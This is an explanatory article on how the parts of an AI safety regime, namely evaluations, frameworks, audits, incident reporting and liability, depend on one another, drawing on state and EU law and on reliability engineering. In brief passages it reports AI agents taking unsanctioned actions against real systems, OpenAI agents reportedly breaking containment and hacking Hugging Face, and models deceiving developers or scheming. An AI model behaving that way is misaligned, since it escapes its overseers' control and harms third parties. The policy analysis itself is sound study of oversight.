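# Do the Parts of an AI Safety Regime Depend on One Another?

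## What are the components of an AI safety regime?

An AI safety regime is the set of measures that governments and AI companies use to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most of the measures apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers mostly identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

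The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Safety regimes for frontier developers cover a narrower set of risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is the model for the other state laws. The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or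 evading the control of its developer or user.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards before releasing models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### The components

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer's own staff usually run evaluations in the weeks before a release, but outside firms and government bodies run them too, and testing can continue after release. An evaluation produces scores, transcripts and a judgment on whether the model has reached some dangerous level of ability. Evaluations also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across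 ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and how it will respond to the results. The developer revises it as models change. A typical framework names a level of ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model at that level. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

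In an audit, an outside party examines whether the developer's claims are true and whether the developer follows its own rules. People often confuse audits with evaluations, which test the model rather than the company. An auditor needs access to test records, internal documents and staff, and produces a report, typically once a year.

Incident reporting requires developers to tell a designated body, usually a government office, about harms, near misses or safety failures within hours or days of discovering them. The office can act on a report at once or compare it with reports from other companies. Whistleblower protection is for cases where a company may prefer not to report. It forbids employers from punishing or silencing employees who take a safety concern to the authorities, so the authorities can learn things that management would not have disclosed.

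A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm, and liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm caused. Courts mostly apply both after harm has occurred, and the result is a judgment or a settlement, though the prospect of paying should also make a company more careful beforehand. Blocking power is a government's authority to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model. Officials can use it before anyone is harmed, if they know enough to justify the order.

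### One case, followed through

Suppose that a developer has trained a new model which can give a person with no laboratory experience real help in making a dangerous pathogen. (The company and the events are invented.)

The company's biology team finds this out six weeks before the planned release. The team asks two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only a web search, to plan work with a harmless virus that poses similar practical problems. Virologists mark the plans, and the group with the model does far better. At this point the company has only a table of scores, which no one is yet required to act on.

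The developer follows its safety framework, in which it has promised that if a model gives novices a large advantage in making a pathogen, it will not release the model until filters stop requests of that kind and the model's weights are under tighter security. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.) Engineers build the filters, testers attack them, and the release goes ahead a month late.

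An auditor later compares the scores, the framework and the release decision with what the company actually did, without repeating the biology tests. She discovers that the filters were switched off for a handful of business customers for three weeks. An engineer on the safety team had noticed this in the first week and raised it with his manager, who told him to leave it. With whistleblower protection, he could have reported it to the state's attorney general and kept his job, and the authorities would have known months before the auditor did.

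The company now checks its logs and finds that one of those customers had used the unfiltered model to get detailed instructions for growing the pathogen. Nobody has fallen ill, and the company closes the account. An incident report would inform a government office, which could alert the police and public health agencies and ask other developers whether they had left the same gap. If the office had blocking power, it could also order the company to withdraw the model until the filters worked, based on the audit and the incident report.

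Suppose instead that the customer grows the pathogen and people die. Their families sue, and the court asks whether the company took reasonable steps. The families' lawyers will want the scores, the framework, the auditor's report and the engineer's messages to his manager, since these show what the company knew and when.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No jurisdiction has all of these components. The table compares four sets of rules: California's SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026; and the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. Only the Californian and European rules are in force as the year ends.

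| Component | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; parts in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Evaluations | As the developer's framework provides | Same, from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | Required |
| Safety framework | Required | From 2027 | From 2028 | Under the Code |
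| Outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | No; the Code provides for outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | From 2027 | Yes, under a general EU directive |
| New duty of care or liability for harm | No | No | No | No |
| Blocking power | No | No | No | Yes, over the EU market |

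None of the three states requires a developer to run any particular evaluation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities, to follow it, and to publish a summary of their assessments and the results when they release a model. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore requires only as much testing as the company has promised. European law directly requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk". Schwab and colleagues found no other binding duty of that kind on model developers in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, which did not include the United States or China.

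*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, uses its title to describe the logic of California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state leaves them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The statute is stronger on disclosure than on checking. California officials can read what companies publish, receive confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use, and hear from whistleblowers, but the law does not require anyone to inspect the companies on site. The report concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, argues for starting with company-designed practices and disclosure because the technology changes faster than prescriptive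 rules can track.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring checks on developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the findings, and the auditor may see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors still largely check whether developers comply with their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains. A developer may satisfy the act by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least as strict. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but later negotiations removed it.

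From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Neither statute lets officials refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not give them the power to block dangerous models. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover if the developer does not comply. That power covers the sale and supply of a model in Europe, but not a training run in California.

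On liability, the three state laws leave existing duties unchanged and give victims no new right to sue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act rule out a private right of action for violations. The families in the pathogen case would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

The same case shows a gap in the reporting rules. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things: unauthorised access to or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Here a customer has obtained instructions for growing a pathogen, but nobody has been hurt and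 the model has deceived no one, so the developer does not have to report it. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, and a shorter deadline does not help when an event falls outside all of them. Schwab and colleagues summarise Gomez and colleagues' comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, which also found no duty to report near misses. The European Code offers another route, since it asks signatories to send the EU's AI Office a risk report on each model and to update the report when they learn something that undermines it.

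When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California concluded that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Nine days after that article appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026), and Congress also has bills to consider.

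Dunne (2026), a commentator on regulation, reads the three state laws as layers of a single design: California supplies transparency, New York adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit. This reading has some merit, since the laws share their scope and most of their definitions, and a company that operates in all three states will be subject to all the layers by 2028. Until then it is subject to only some of the layers, and a court or Congress could remove one at any time.

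SB 53 and the RAISE Act both contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law valid if a court strikes down one provision. The clause doesn't ensure that the remaining provisions would still work. This reference is about how well the other components of a safety regime work, and whether people have reason to trust them, when lawmakers or companies remove, weaken or never adopt one. Some people think the components succeed or fail together, because each relies on what the others produce. Others think each component helps by itself, so an incomplete regime is still worth having and adding to. Still others think some components can replace others. For example, strict liability for harm might make much of the reporting and auditing unnecessary.

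## What does it mean for one component to depend on another?

Component A of a safety regime depends on component B if, without B, A would work less well or people would have less reason to trust it. B can support A in four ways: it can produce output that A needs (information), give people a reason to carry out A honestly (incentive), build up staff or institutions that A needs (capacity), or give outsiders grounds to believe A's results (credibility).

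### Four kinds of dependence

Audits depend on evaluations for information. If the biology team in the invented pathogen case had run no tests, the auditor would have had nothing to judge the release decision against. This kind of gap is often the easiest to fill, because the information can come from another source. For example, a government laboratory could run the missing tests and give the auditor the scores.

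Evaluations in turn depend on audits to motivate careful testing. A developer can test a model carelessly, for instance by giving the volunteers too little time with it, and still publish respectable scores. A developer that expects an auditor to read the test records has a reason to do the work properly, even in years when the auditor finds nothing wrong. The damage from dropping the audit would be hard to see, since the developer would go on publishing the same kind of scores.

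One component can also build another's capacity, though this takes longer. The auditors that developers must hire under the Illinois act will have to understand biological and cyber evaluations well enough to criticise them. A government institute that runs evaluations trains people who can do this, and some of them may later join audit firms. In *Choice of policy instruments for modern regulation*, Britain's Environment Agency recommended raising people's awareness and ability to comply before applying standards or incentives, because a tough standard without that preparation would probably be less effective and less efficient. Even if a government closed its institute, the auditors who trained there would still be competent until their methods went out of date.

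Credibility concerns what outsiders can reasonably believe. A developer might follow its framework fully, but a reader who sees only the framework and a summary of results can't tell whether it did. A competent audit gives the reader a way to tell. A developer can also seem safer than it is, since a superficial audit may lead people to trust evaluations that don't deserve it.

Two components can depend on each other in several of these ways at once. Auditors rely on evaluations for information, and evaluations need audits to give the company an incentive to test honestly and to make its results credible. Giving auditors test results from a government laboratory instead would therefore do little to make the company's own testing more honest.

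### Complements and substitutes

Economists have a test for whether two things are worth more together. Let v stand for the safety gained from a set of components, measured for example as the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Components A and B are complements when

v(A and B) − v(B) > v(A) − v(neither).

A and B are complements if A adds more value when B is already there than it adds by itself, and substitutes if it adds less. If v is the value of the regime with the given components, A and B are complements when v(A and B) − v(B) > v(A) − v(neither). Rearranging the terms gives v(A and B) + v(neither) > v(A) + v(B), which stays the same if A and B are swapped. So if evaluations make audits more valuable, audits make evaluations more valuable by the same amount, even if the reasons differ.

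Reliability engineers use the same test, which they call "joint reliability importance". *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) defines it for two parts of a machine. It is the probability that the machine works when both parts work, minus the probability that it works when only the first does, minus the probability that it works when only the second does, plus the probability that it works when neither does. The parts are complements if the result is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

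Two simple cases show the extremes. Suppose an evaluation detects a dangerous ability and a rule in the framework then stops the release. If each is useless without the other, the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so they are perfect complements. Now suppose a model has two filters, either of which would stop a dangerous request. The sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the filters are perfect substitutes. The backup safeguards that engineers call defense in depth are therefore substitutes by this test. A second filter is still useful because real filters sometimes fail, though it adds less than it would if the first did not exist.

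The test also makes the disagreement about AI regimes more precise. The view that the components work only together means, in its strictest version, that v(A) and v(B) are no higher than v(neither). Others think each component helps by itself, so that v(A) and v(B) are both higher than v(neither), which can be true of complements as well as substitutes. For example, a published safety framework might do a little good alone and much more with an audit. To find out, an observer would need to compare four situations: both components, each one alone, and neither.

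### What happens when one component is removed

Nuclear engineers measure how much a plant's safety relies on a single component. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined two such measures. "Risk reduction worth" identifies the components whose improvement would lower the risk most, and "risk achievement worth" identifies those that matter most to keep in working order. *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012) defines risk achievement worth as the risk when the component has failed, divided by the risk in the base case. A ratio of 1 means that losing the component leaves the risk unchanged, and a ratio of 3 means that the risk triples.

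The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 dangers arise in a regime with three components. Evaluations miss 20 percent of them, which leaves 200. The audit misses 30 percent of those, which leaves 60, and incident response misses 40 percent of the rest, which leaves 24, or 2.4 percent of the original dangers. This assumes the components fail independently; a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards, would let more dangers through. The table shows what happens when lawmakers remove the audit, under three assumptions about how the developer reacts.

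| Situation | Evaluations miss | Audit misses | Incident response misses | All miss | Risk achievement worth of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% | – |
| No audit; testing unchanged | 20% | – | 40% | 8% | 3.3 |
| No audit; testing grows lax | 50% | – | 40% | 20% | 8.3 |
| No audit; testing improves | 10% | – | 40% | 4% | 1.7 |

If the audit is removed and testing stays the same, the risk rises from 2.4 to 8 percent. If the developer also tests less carefully because no auditor will check, evaluations miss half of the dangers and the risk reaches 20 percent. The risk would be the same if both the audit and incident response were lost but evaluations stayed as good as before.

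The last row assumes that the developer worries more about lawsuits once it has no auditor's report to show a court, and so tests harder. Liability then partly replaces the audit, a possibility that the economist Steven Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation helps to assess. But the risk is still 1.7 times as high as with the audit. Evaluations would have to miss no more than 6 percent of dangers to make up for the loss completely.

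The ratio ranges from 1.7 to 8.3 only because the developer reacts differently. Engineers calculating the effect of a failed valve can often leave such reactions out. But even in engineering, as Eryilmaz and colleagues point out, the failure of one part can affect how others function, and analysts may assume independence mainly for mathematical convenience.

A high ratio doesn't show that two components are complements. With incident response in place, the risk is 40 percent with neither evaluations nor the audit, 12 percent with only the audit, and 2.4 percent with both. Evaluations therefore remove 9.6 percentage points of risk when there is an audit, but without one they remove 32 points if testing stays the same and 20 points if it grows lax. The two components are substitutes in either case, because evaluations remove more risk without the audit than with it. They would become complements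 only if unaudited evaluations missed more than 76 percent of dangers.

Comparing ratios instead of percentage points changes the result in the lax case. Evaluations divide the risk by five when there is an audit and by only two when there isn't, which would make the components complements. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the components depend on each other, because they use different measures. Percentage points are the better guide to the number of people harmed, because expected harm is proportional to the probability.

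Risk achievement worth has other limits. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the US nuclear regulator that analysts usually rate parts one at a time, although a group of parts may matter even when no single part does. The committee also found the cut-offs for calling a part important, such as a ratio above 2, somewhat arbitrary. Borgonovo and Smith add that uncertainty about the inputs can change the parts' ranking. For AI regimes, where the failure rates are guesses, the measure is more useful for seeing what an assumption implies than for ranking components.

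### Which policy instruments work together

Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair studied combinations of policies in *Smart Regulation*, a 1998 book about environmental protection. *Designing Smart Regulation*, an abridged version of the book's last chapter by Gunningham and Sinclair, argues that several policies usually work better than one, but that some combinations are useless or harmful.

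Voluntary programmes and minimum standards complement each other when the programme sets a higher target than the standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme encouraged companies to cut toxic releases further than the law required, while the legal limits still applied to companies that didn't take part. If both had set the same target, one would at best have duplicated the other. The same reasoning suggests that a developer's safety framework adds something to a legal standard only if it commits the developer to more than the standard requires.

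In other combinations, the policies interfere with each other. A carbon tax keeps the total cost of reducing emissions down by letting the companies that can cut emissions cheaply do most of the cutting. If every company must also reach a set level of energy efficiency, companies have less freedom to decide how much to cut, and the tax loses its main advantage. Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that for some pairs, such as individual companies' voluntary efforts and self-regulation by an industry association, the outcome depends on the context.

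The best-documented case of dependence in *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards across the industry. It relied on education, peer pressure and increasingly threatening letters, and most operators responded. A few did not, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. *Smart regulation* calls the commission the "gorilla in the closet". In the terms used here, self-regulation depended on the government's blocking power for incentive, even though the government rarely had to use that power against most of the industry.

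Information mattered more in the case of toxic chemicals. Investors could reward cleaner companies and punish dirtier ones only after the government made companies disclose their releases. Insurers, too, can often learn little about a company beyond what it has to disclose, according to Gunningham and Sinclair. So an insurer that wanted to charge careless AI developers more would need incident reports or audits.

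A well-chosen rule can depend less on other parts of a regime, as the rules for oil tankers show. Penalties for deliberately discharging oil at sea had almost no effect, because authorities could rarely catch a ship in the act and often lacked the resources or the will to prosecute. A later rule required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Shipowners could not avoid it, because they needed shipbuilders, insurers and the classification societies that certify ships, and none of these had a reason to help them evade the rule. An inspector can also see whether a ship has the right tanks without watching the crew.

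Gunningham and Sinclair still don't recommend using every instrument at once, because companies can comply with only so many requirements, governments have limited money, and the instruments may conflict. They generally advise starting with the least intrusive measure that could work and adding stronger ones if it fails. The American Enterprise Institute's case for beginning with company-designed practices and disclosure is close to this advice. But Gunningham and Sinclair make an exception for catastrophic or irreversible harm, where they would apply several instruments together from the start, because the disaster may happen before the regulator learns how much pressure is needed. This exception fits California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it better than the general advice does, since they are about catastrophic risk.

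These conclusions rest mostly on case studies and reasoning about how companies respond. Few governments have followed the advice closely enough to test it. Gunningham and Sinclair themselves say that policymakers have tended to pick a "grab bag" of tools instead of ones that fit together, with mixed results. The Environment Agency also called for more evidence on how, and to what extent, combinations of instruments work.

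### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem that bears on any attempt to adopt part of an ideal package. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates its mathematics from its original use in economics. There is a list of variables, x₁ to xₙ, a goal F to make as large as possible, and a constraint G that limits which combinations are available. At the best available point, the rate at which any two variables trade off in the goal equals the rate at which the constraint lets one replace the other:

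Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Gᵢ/Gⱼ, where Fᵢ is the effect on F of a small change in xᵢ.

Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions cannot be met, satisfying the rest is not, in general, the best course. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who sets out to make a chocolate cake but has no chocolate. The cook would do better to buy a cake or make something else than to follow the rest of the recipe.

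Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, works through an example with three goods that people value equally. Ideally, no good would be taxed. Suppose that one good has a 10 percent tax that the government can't remove. Removing a tax below 9.6 percent on a second good then makes people worse off, even though the ideal includes no tax on that good. The two taxes had partly balanced each other, and removing one pushes people away from the good that is still taxed. If the fixed tax is 100 percent, removing any tax of up to 61 percent on the second good does harm.

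Publishing evaluation results might work the same way. In an ideal regime, the law would require developers to run specified tests and publish the results. If the law requires only publication, developers have a reason to avoid any test that might produce an embarrassing result. The public could then know less about the dangers even though developers publish more results. This concern applies to SB 53, which lets developers choose their tests, though whether they actually avoid tests for this reason is an empirical question.

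The theorem applies only when the variables interact, as Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. If two components have separate effects and don't compete for the same money or staff, losing one is no reason to change the other. Schwarz adds that the result concerns the balance between variables and does not show that getting closer to an ideal is generally a mistake. The proof also assumes quantities that can change by small amounts, such as a tax rate, whereas a legislature often either adopts an audit requirement or does not. For AI regimes, the theorem serves as a warning that partial packages can backfire, but it can't be used to predict which ones will.

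Economists have also argued about what to do when nobody knows how the parts interact. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in 1977 that policymakers should then follow the ideal rules wherever they can. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replied that Ng's assumptions favour leaving things as they are, and that no general rule holds under more realistic assumptions. If Lipsey is right, the theory supports neither adopting whichever components can pass nor waiting until the whole package can pass.

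### Two proposals for AI

The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI requires standards for what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for developers to meet them, and evidence that they do. The standards depend on incentives, without which developers have less reason to follow them (incentive dependence). They also depend on evidence, without which competitors, governments and the public can't know whether anyone is following them (credibility dependence). Brundage thinks a lack of evidence also weakens the incentives, because companies that suspect their rivals of cutting corners may do the same.

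Whistleblower protection is his clearest example of credibility. If employees can safely report violations and none do, outsiders have some reason to think there are no flagrant violations. The same silence would be much weaker evidence at a company that punished people for speaking up.

Brundage treats standards, incentives and evidence as complements, but he does not claim that every component is necessary. In his account, different sources of incentive can partly replace one another. He would prefer federal fines for developers that break the standards, but he accepts that government purchasing rules, insurance or investors could supply the incentive instead. He also says that the list leaves things out, including sharing information about incidents. He supports his account with reasoning and comparisons with industries such as food and aviation. He has doubts about one comparison, because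 it isn't obvious to him that insurance against cyberattacks has been a great success.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, makes a stronger claim, calling the three pillars of its plan for federal law both "mutually reinforcing" and "inseparable". The pillars, set out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by Iskandar Haykel and Morgan Plummer, are binding federal standards for developers' safety frameworks, independent assurance that developers meet those standards, and confidential reports to the government on how far AI is automating AI research. Complements reinforce each other, but they are inseparable only if each achieves nothing without the rest.

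For each pillar, ARI states what would happen "without it". If companies define safety for themselves, "there are no standards". This is closer to a definition than a claim about dependence, since ARI does not count a company's own rules as a standard. Without assurance, the minimum level of safety would rest on developers' promises. This claim is about both credibility and incentives, because a promise that nobody checks is easier to break. The claim about transparency is about information. If only the developers know how quickly automated research is advancing, the government can't tell when its standards and examinations have fallen behind.

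The details of the plan show more dependence between components than its slogans do. Incident reports and whistleblowers can prompt a special examination of a developer, and what examiners find feeds into the next set of standards. Testing a model can reveal that it has crossed a danger threshold and that the developer has not responded, and inspecting the company can reveal that it never ran the tests. ARI sees no healthy market of independent verifiers today, so government examiners would do all the work at first and keep a share of it permanently.

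ARI supports the plan with arguments and with analogies to the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of large banks, the US board that inspects the auditors of public companies, and the reports that those companies file with the securities regulator. The analogies show that governments can build such arrangements, but not that the pillars are "inseparable", because they don't show what happens to one pillar when another is missing. ARI also calls the state laws on published frameworks "necessary steps", even though those laws set no minimum standard of adequacy, which suggests that it thinks frameworks achieve something on their own.

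The plan is more careful about the liability of private verifiers. ARI would consider shielding verifiers from some lawsuits while government examiners are checking the same things, partly to help a market for verification form. The plan would reduce that protection once developers and the public rely mainly on the verifiers, because a careless verifier could then do serious damage. The right amount of liability therefore depends on whether the government examiners are still there. A legislature that copied the early protection but cut the examiners would adopt the part of the plan most likely to backfire.

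## Do separate safeguards fail independently?

In the removal example, evaluations, an audit and incident response together missed 2.4 percent of dangers. That figure comes from multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the three fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. If every danger that got past the evaluations also got past the other two, the three together would miss 20 percent, the same as the evaluations alone.

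### From reactors to AI

Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that one can fail without causing harm. Nuclear engineers developed the idea gradually, first putting physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world and later adding ways to protect the barriers. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10), a 1996 report by advisers to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out the mature version.

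It has five levels, and each is used if the one before it fails. Careful design and construction prevent most faults. Control systems detect the faults that still occur and bring the plant back to normal. If they can't, emergency systems deal with the kinds of accident the designers planned for. Staff have procedures for managing worse accidents, and the authorities can shelter or evacuate people outside the plant and control their food.

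INSAG-10 calls the independence of the levels "a key element". A fire, flood or earthquake can cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Designers therefore put backup systems in separate places, so that one fire can't reach them all, and build them in different ways, so that one design or maintenance mistake can't disable them all. Independent levels aren't feasible against a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor vessel, so engineers rely on better materials, wider safety margins and regular inspection. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends the doctrine to small modular reactors.

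INSAG-10 states that having several levels of safeguards does not justify running a nuclear plant without one of them, so all five are normally available whenever the reactor is producing power. This doesn't imply that four levels are useless without the fifth. California's SB 53 has no such rule, and a developer there may release a model even if no outside auditor has ever examined the company.

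In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Bengio and colleagues apply this model to AI and compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together prevent many infections even though none stops every one. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also filter what users type and what the model answers. Society can add further layers, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues describe these layers as independent, but that assumption needs checking.

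The Swiss cheese picture can also make safeguards look like backups for one another when they aren't. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Swiss cheese-style" set of measures for models that companies use only internally. The measures include tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals of its own), limits on which staff may use a model, oversight bodies, and emergency plans made with governments. Each layer addresses particular threats. Limiting staff access does little about a scheming model that authorised staff are using, so it may not make up for a failure of the scheming tests.

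### How much a shared cause matters

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail at once for a single shared reason. Suppose that each safeguard fails with probability p, and that a fraction β (beta) of its failures come from a cause that disables all the safeguards together. The other failures are independent. For two safeguards,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

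If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. If a fifth of each one's failures instead come from a shared cause, that cause makes both fail 2 percent of the time. Each also fails for unrelated reasons 8 percent of the time, and those failures coincide 0.64 percent of the time. In total, both fail about 2.6 percent of the time.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
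|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

When safeguards share a cause of failure, the third adds little and the next seven add almost nothing. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states the general rule that no number of backups can bring the risk below the probability of the common-cause failure. Removing shared causes can be better than adding safeguards. If a tenth of failures share a cause, two safeguards fail together 1.8 percent of the time, a lower rate than ten safeguards achieve when a fifth of failures share a cause.

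The model is crude because it treats all the safeguards as alike and assumes that the shared cause always disables every one of them. Engineers also have trouble measuring β, since common-cause failures are rare even in nuclear plants. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to pool records of these failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI regimes, so any value of β for them is a guess.

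### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One way to make safeguards independent is to have different people build them. Software engineers proposed this in 1978 and called it N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the combination can be much more reliable than any one of them. Some engineers concluded that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

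*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 randomly generated tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

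Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so habits picked up at the same university can't fully explain the overlap.

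About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One suggested explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. When the researchers asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

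The second program still helped. The published counts imply that a typical program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while two programs picked at random failed together only about 13 times. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one joint failure would have been expected. In the beta-factor model, only about 2 percent of failures were shared, yet joint failures were about 36 times as frequent as they would have been under independence. The more reliable each safeguard is, the more a small shared fraction matters, because independent failures then rarely coincide.

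Knight and Leveson noted that their result might not extend to other programs, and that the students' programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that when software has to be extremely reliable, no experiment can show that separate versions fail independently.

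According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea has recently come back because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Cost used to be a major obstacle. But cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent, since versions from the same model could easily share its mistakes.

### Seven ways of aligning a model

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques:

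- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another AI's ratings instead.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
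- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and trains a stronger AI on the results.

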